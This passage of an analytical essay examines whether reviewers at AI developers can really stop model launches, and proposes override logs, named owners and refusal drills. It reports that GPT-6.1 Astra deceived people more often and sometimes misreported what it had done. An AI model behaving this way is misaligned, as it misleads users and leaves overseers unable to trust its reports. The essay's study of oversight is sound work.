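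| Anthropic's next model (30 November) | The start of training, by at least six weeks | Dario Amodei | Not known, but Amodei was in favour | Better security and alignment | Six weeks in a close race | None known |

Without evidence that a senior person wanted to go ahead and was overruled, each of these decisions could have come from either a binding gate or managers who agreed with their reviewers. People inside these companies may still have argued fiercely about any of them.

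### Shelving, delay, restricted access and delayed training

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, although other outlets called the decision a delay. The difference between abandoning a release and delaying it matters less if a replacement arrives quickly. OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Customers who expected a new Astra in October therefore waited at most eight weeks.

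In an ordinary delay, the same model comes out later. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He had a reason to publicise the delay because it supported his argument that companies could be careful on their own.

Restricted access is a partial launch, because some customers can use the model and the company can charge them for it. Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but offered it only to a few partners working on cyber defence until its safeguards were ready in June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Amodei counts this as holding the model back for four months. Testing would have taken some of that time anyway, so the extra delay was probably shorter.

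Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, Business Today reported. Companies often give a few customers early access for ordinary commercial reasons, so this may not have been a safety measure. According to Freedom Bunker, Google rolled out four frontier models in the Gemini 4 family from mid-October to 18 November. That pace doesn't suggest that Google was slowing down.

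Anthropic's November decision concerned pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model didn't exist yet, so reviewers had no test results that could justify refusing it, and the decision is little evidence about the company's release gate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in the model's release, but the essay it covers announced a delay in its training.

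Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This pause is closer to a release gate, as it applies until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse, but the company itself decides when it has met that condition. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

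### What the executives wanted

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of the five that testing can stop a planned launch. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became hard. But it deceived people more often and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, citing Jain's comments to The Wall Street Journal, adds that it did worse than the earlier version on two safety evaluations.

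But businesses don't want an assistant that claims to have finished a job it hasn't done, so a manager who cared only about sales might have held this model back too. A clearer test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

Sam Altman had his own reasons to accept the decision. Scripps News reported at the time that he was already calling for a slowdown. The announcement came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, but AI executives were also due to meet Trump in Washington the next day, under pressure to show that they could control their products. Helen Toner called it "a good decision" in an NPR interview (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*). She may well be right, but that doesn't show that anyone could have stopped management from making a bad decision.

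Mythos was closer to the clearer test, since its hacking skills mostly threatened people who weren't Anthropic's customers. But Amodei has publicly defended the restriction. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei cited the restriction in October while defending Anthropic's strategy of trying to raise safety standards by competing at the frontier. He was answering Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had also commented on OpenAI's board committee. Amodei may have first opposed the restriction and later taken credit for it, but there is no evidence that he did.

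Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had also argued for slower development before the company announced the training delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The delay followed his own advice, so it doesn't show that he submitted to anyone else's authority. Anthropic presented the delay and its other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

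### What the delays cost

A company that gives up a lot for safety shows that it takes safety seriously. By Baker and colleagues' reasoning, the sacrifice would also show that a gate can hold under pressure, provided management had wanted to launch. Outsiders can't easily measure what a company gave up, though, and most of the estimates come from the companies.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Nolan reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Moving so many people is harder to fake than changing a date that nobody outside the company had seen.

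How much progress a delay gives up also depends on the pace of development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On that measure, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

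Investors didn't seem to think the delay would hurt Anthropic badly. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement and closed up 15.9 per cent. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forced index funds to buy it. The shares had also fallen the week before. Nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay.

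The same article asks how outsiders could know that the delay happened, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The best evidence is the prospectus of 26 October, in which Anthropic told prospective investors that it had recently delayed training a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the author, although very critical of Anthropic, believes that some delay did occur. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it to the public in his essay.

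### Four parts of a checkable answer

Because announcements prove so little, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any company that claims somebody can stop a launch. Its answer must contain:

- **A named owner.** This is a person with defined authority who can explain the decision afterwards. A committee or job title isn't enough.
- **A date.** The company says when the arrangement came into force, or when it will.
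- **A number.** Outsiders need something they can measure, such as how many decisions reviewers challenged or how long checking took.
- **A stop that someone has used or tested.** Independent observers should watch any test. If nobody has ever used or tested the stop, the company should say so.

If a company's answer lacked any of the four, they would name the company and publish the answer as a non-answer. They say they would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. Outsiders would learn from that admission that the power is untried, whereas a description can make an untried power look established.

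Two of the arrangements described earlier would do only moderately well:

| Part | OpenAI's board committee | Anthropic's two signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Zico Kolter is the chair, but the power belongs to the committee | The chief executive and a designated officer |
| Date | Confirmed in October 2025 | Current version in force from May 2026 |
| Number | Two formal requests for delay, which Kolter disclosed in court | None known |
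| Stop used or tested | Requests, but no known order to halt | No known refusal by either person |

Barring committees from holding the power to refuse a launch seems too strict. A chief executive can put more pressure on one person than on five, and a committee can publish how each member voted. The rule makes more sense for approving a launch or overriding a refusal, where the person responsible might otherwise avoid blame by acting through a group. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly recognise this difference. They want the public to know who overrode a warning, but would keep the names of those who raised it confidential so that junior staff can object safely.

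Naming people also has a drawback. The authors warn that someone with too much personal exposure will choose whatever is easiest to defend, which for a reviewer may mean refusing everything. They acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't show that their measures would work, and three of the authors develop tools for this kind of decision review. Their four requirements are still useful because a reader can check whether an answer meets them without trusting the authors or the company.

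### Why a count of stops is not a score

The number of launches reviewers have stopped is a poor basis for ranking companies, because it also depends on how ready the submitted models are. Suppose reviewers refuse eight of 40 launches at one company and one of 40 at another. The first company may have braver reviewers, or its engineers may keep submitting models with faults they should have fixed months earlier. The lower count at the second may mean that its reviewers are timid, or that its teams ask for advice early and rarely submit a model that isn't ready.

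Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore warn that "a count of stops is not a score". They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is better evidence of control, because good reviewers often get a problem fixed before they need to refuse. They also want a record of why each stop was necessary, which would help separate the explanations in the example.

A record of many smaller interventions can also mislead, as banking shows. The Swiss regulator FINMA had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, though never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A count of changes at the bank might have looked reassuring until then, but it would not have shown whether FINMA would take the most drastic step when it had to.

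Companies can also manipulate the number of changes. If a board rewards reviewers for changes, the reviewers can ask for trivial ones, and a launch team can leave in an obvious flaw for them to find. The size of each change therefore matters, since removing a model's ability to run code without supervision is a much bigger concession than rewriting a warning label.

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from what happens when a check disappears. For centuries, the Catholic Church had a "devil's advocate", an official who argued against proposed saints. The Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, and John Paul II canonised more saints than his predecessors of the previous five centuries combined, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. This suggests the office had been holding candidates back, although a pope who wanted more saints might have canonised more even with the office intact.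 A jump in launches after an AI developer loosened its gate would be similar evidence, but it would be hard to interpret while the whole industry is speeding up.

### Reading an override log

An override log lists every review, what the reviewers recommended and what happened next. Suppose a company publishes these totals for a year:

| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews | 40 |
| Refusals | 6 |
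| Refusals upheld | 4 |
| Refusals overridden | 2 |
| Launches changed after a challenge | 9 |

The reviewers refused in 15 per cent of cases, so an outsider could conclude that they are willing to refuse. Their refusals don't bind, because somebody can overrule them. The reviews still have some effect, since at least nine launches changed.

The totals don't show whether the nine changed launches include any of the six that reviewers refused. If they include all six, 31 launches went through without a refusal or a change. If they include none, 25 did. The company could settle this by publishing one line for each review.

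Two overrides out of six is a rate of 33 per cent, but six cases are too few to predict the next one. If each refusal had the same independent chance of being overridden, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from 4 to 78 per cent. The chances also aren't the same if managers are more likely to overrule reviewers on important launches. Two companies could publish identical totals with very different gates:

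| | Routine updates refused | Of those, upheld | Flagship models refused | Of those, upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Company B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Company A follows its reviewers' decisions unless a launch is valuable, as Baker and colleagues' theory predicts. Company B's management overrides the gate only on small models and obeys it on the ones that matter most. The log should therefore group launches by commercial importance and by how severe the possible harm is.

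Even a detailed log leaves out models that the company never reviewed. If the company launched 50 models and reviewed 40, the ten missing models may be a bigger problem than the two overrides. Outsiders can compare the log with the company's public releases, but they need an auditor's help to find models that only its own staff use. Toner told NPR that auditors who work under voluntary arrangements are "a little bit at the mercy of the company", so legal protection for their access would make the log more trustworthy.

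The chief executive may have agreed with all four upheld refusals, so they may not show that the gate binds. Before showing the chief executive and the launch owner the reviewers' decision, the company could ask them to write down whether they want to launch. If the chief executive had written "launch" in one of the four cases and the model stayed unreleased, that case would give outsiders stronger evidence than the other three combined. An executive could game this by writing "launch" every time, so that every delay looked like obedience. Requiring reasons and checking them against emails and sales plans from the same week would help.

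Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about challenges that staff log only after the decision, which make it look as though an objection could have changed the outcome when it couldn't. An automatic timestamp on each entry would make this harder. For security, the company could delay publication by a few months and leave out technical details, as long as it still disclosed every override, its date and who ordered it.

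### Running a refusal drill

A company that has never refused a launch can still test whether a refusal would take effect. In a drill, reviewers refuse a practice release without warning, and observers time what happens. The release should be a harmless stand-in that goes through the same software and approvals as a real model. An invented drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reviewers refuse the practice release, which the company has scheduled for noon |
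| 10:04 | The release system cancels the noon launch |
| 10:20 | The launch owner's engineers try to launch it with their normal access and fail |
| 10:45 | They try emergency access, which works in one region and sends an alert to the board committee |
| 11:30 | Observers find a separate copy on a partner's servers, still set to launch at noon |
| 11:50 | The partner cancels its launch |

The company's report that its system cancelled the launch within four minutes would be true but incomplete, because the engineers got round the refusal in one region within the hour, and the partner would have launched its copy of the model at noon if the observers hadn't noticed it. The test's useful result is the list of faults to fix before a real refusal.

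Observers from outside the launch team should choose the drill dates, including nights and holidays, when the people who can sign or revoke an approval may be hard to reach. One successful drill proves little. If a refusal would fail one time in ten, five drills in a row would still have a 59 per cent chance of all succeeding, and it would take 22 drills to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing the software automatically every week would take little effort, and occasional full drills could then test the people.

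The board committee could also test the reviewers by secretly submitting a model with a safeguard switched off and seeing whether they notice and refuse it. This would measure detection and, partly, willingness to refuse, whereas the timed drill mostly measures execution. Observers could test coverage by asking a product team to launch something small without registering it and seeing whether anybody objects.

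No drill can fully test whether a chief executive would respect a refusal, because blocking a practice release loses no revenue and the executive has little reason to resist. The company could raise the stakes a little by blocking a real but minor update for two days. For a flagship model, the best available evidence that a refusal would hold is still a real dispute that the chief executive lost.

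### What developers publish today

Developers publish much more about their tests than about their decisions. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release and use outside testers, but that this doesn't mean the tests "have any teeth".

As of early December 2026, no developer was known to have published an override log, the number of launches its reviewers had refused, the number of launches that changed after a challenge, or the results of a refusal drill for a model release. Some developers may keep such logs or run such drills privately.

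OpenAI comes closest on timing with its figure of 35 seconds, but that is for cutting off a research job, not stopping a launch. Kolter's two requests for delay are the closest thing to a published count of refusals.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. These figures wouldn't show that the model was safe, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. But if building times kept falling while checking times didn't, outsiders could see that reviewers were coming under more pressure. No developer was known to publish both figures either.

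A developer could start with a governance map, which lists who can stop a launch, who can override them and who must hear about it. Its proponents argue that one company could publish this without waiting for its rivals, since it reveals nothing about the models. They admit that it would also show people where to apply pressure. That risk seems modest for a company that already publicly names its chief executive, board and safety leaders.
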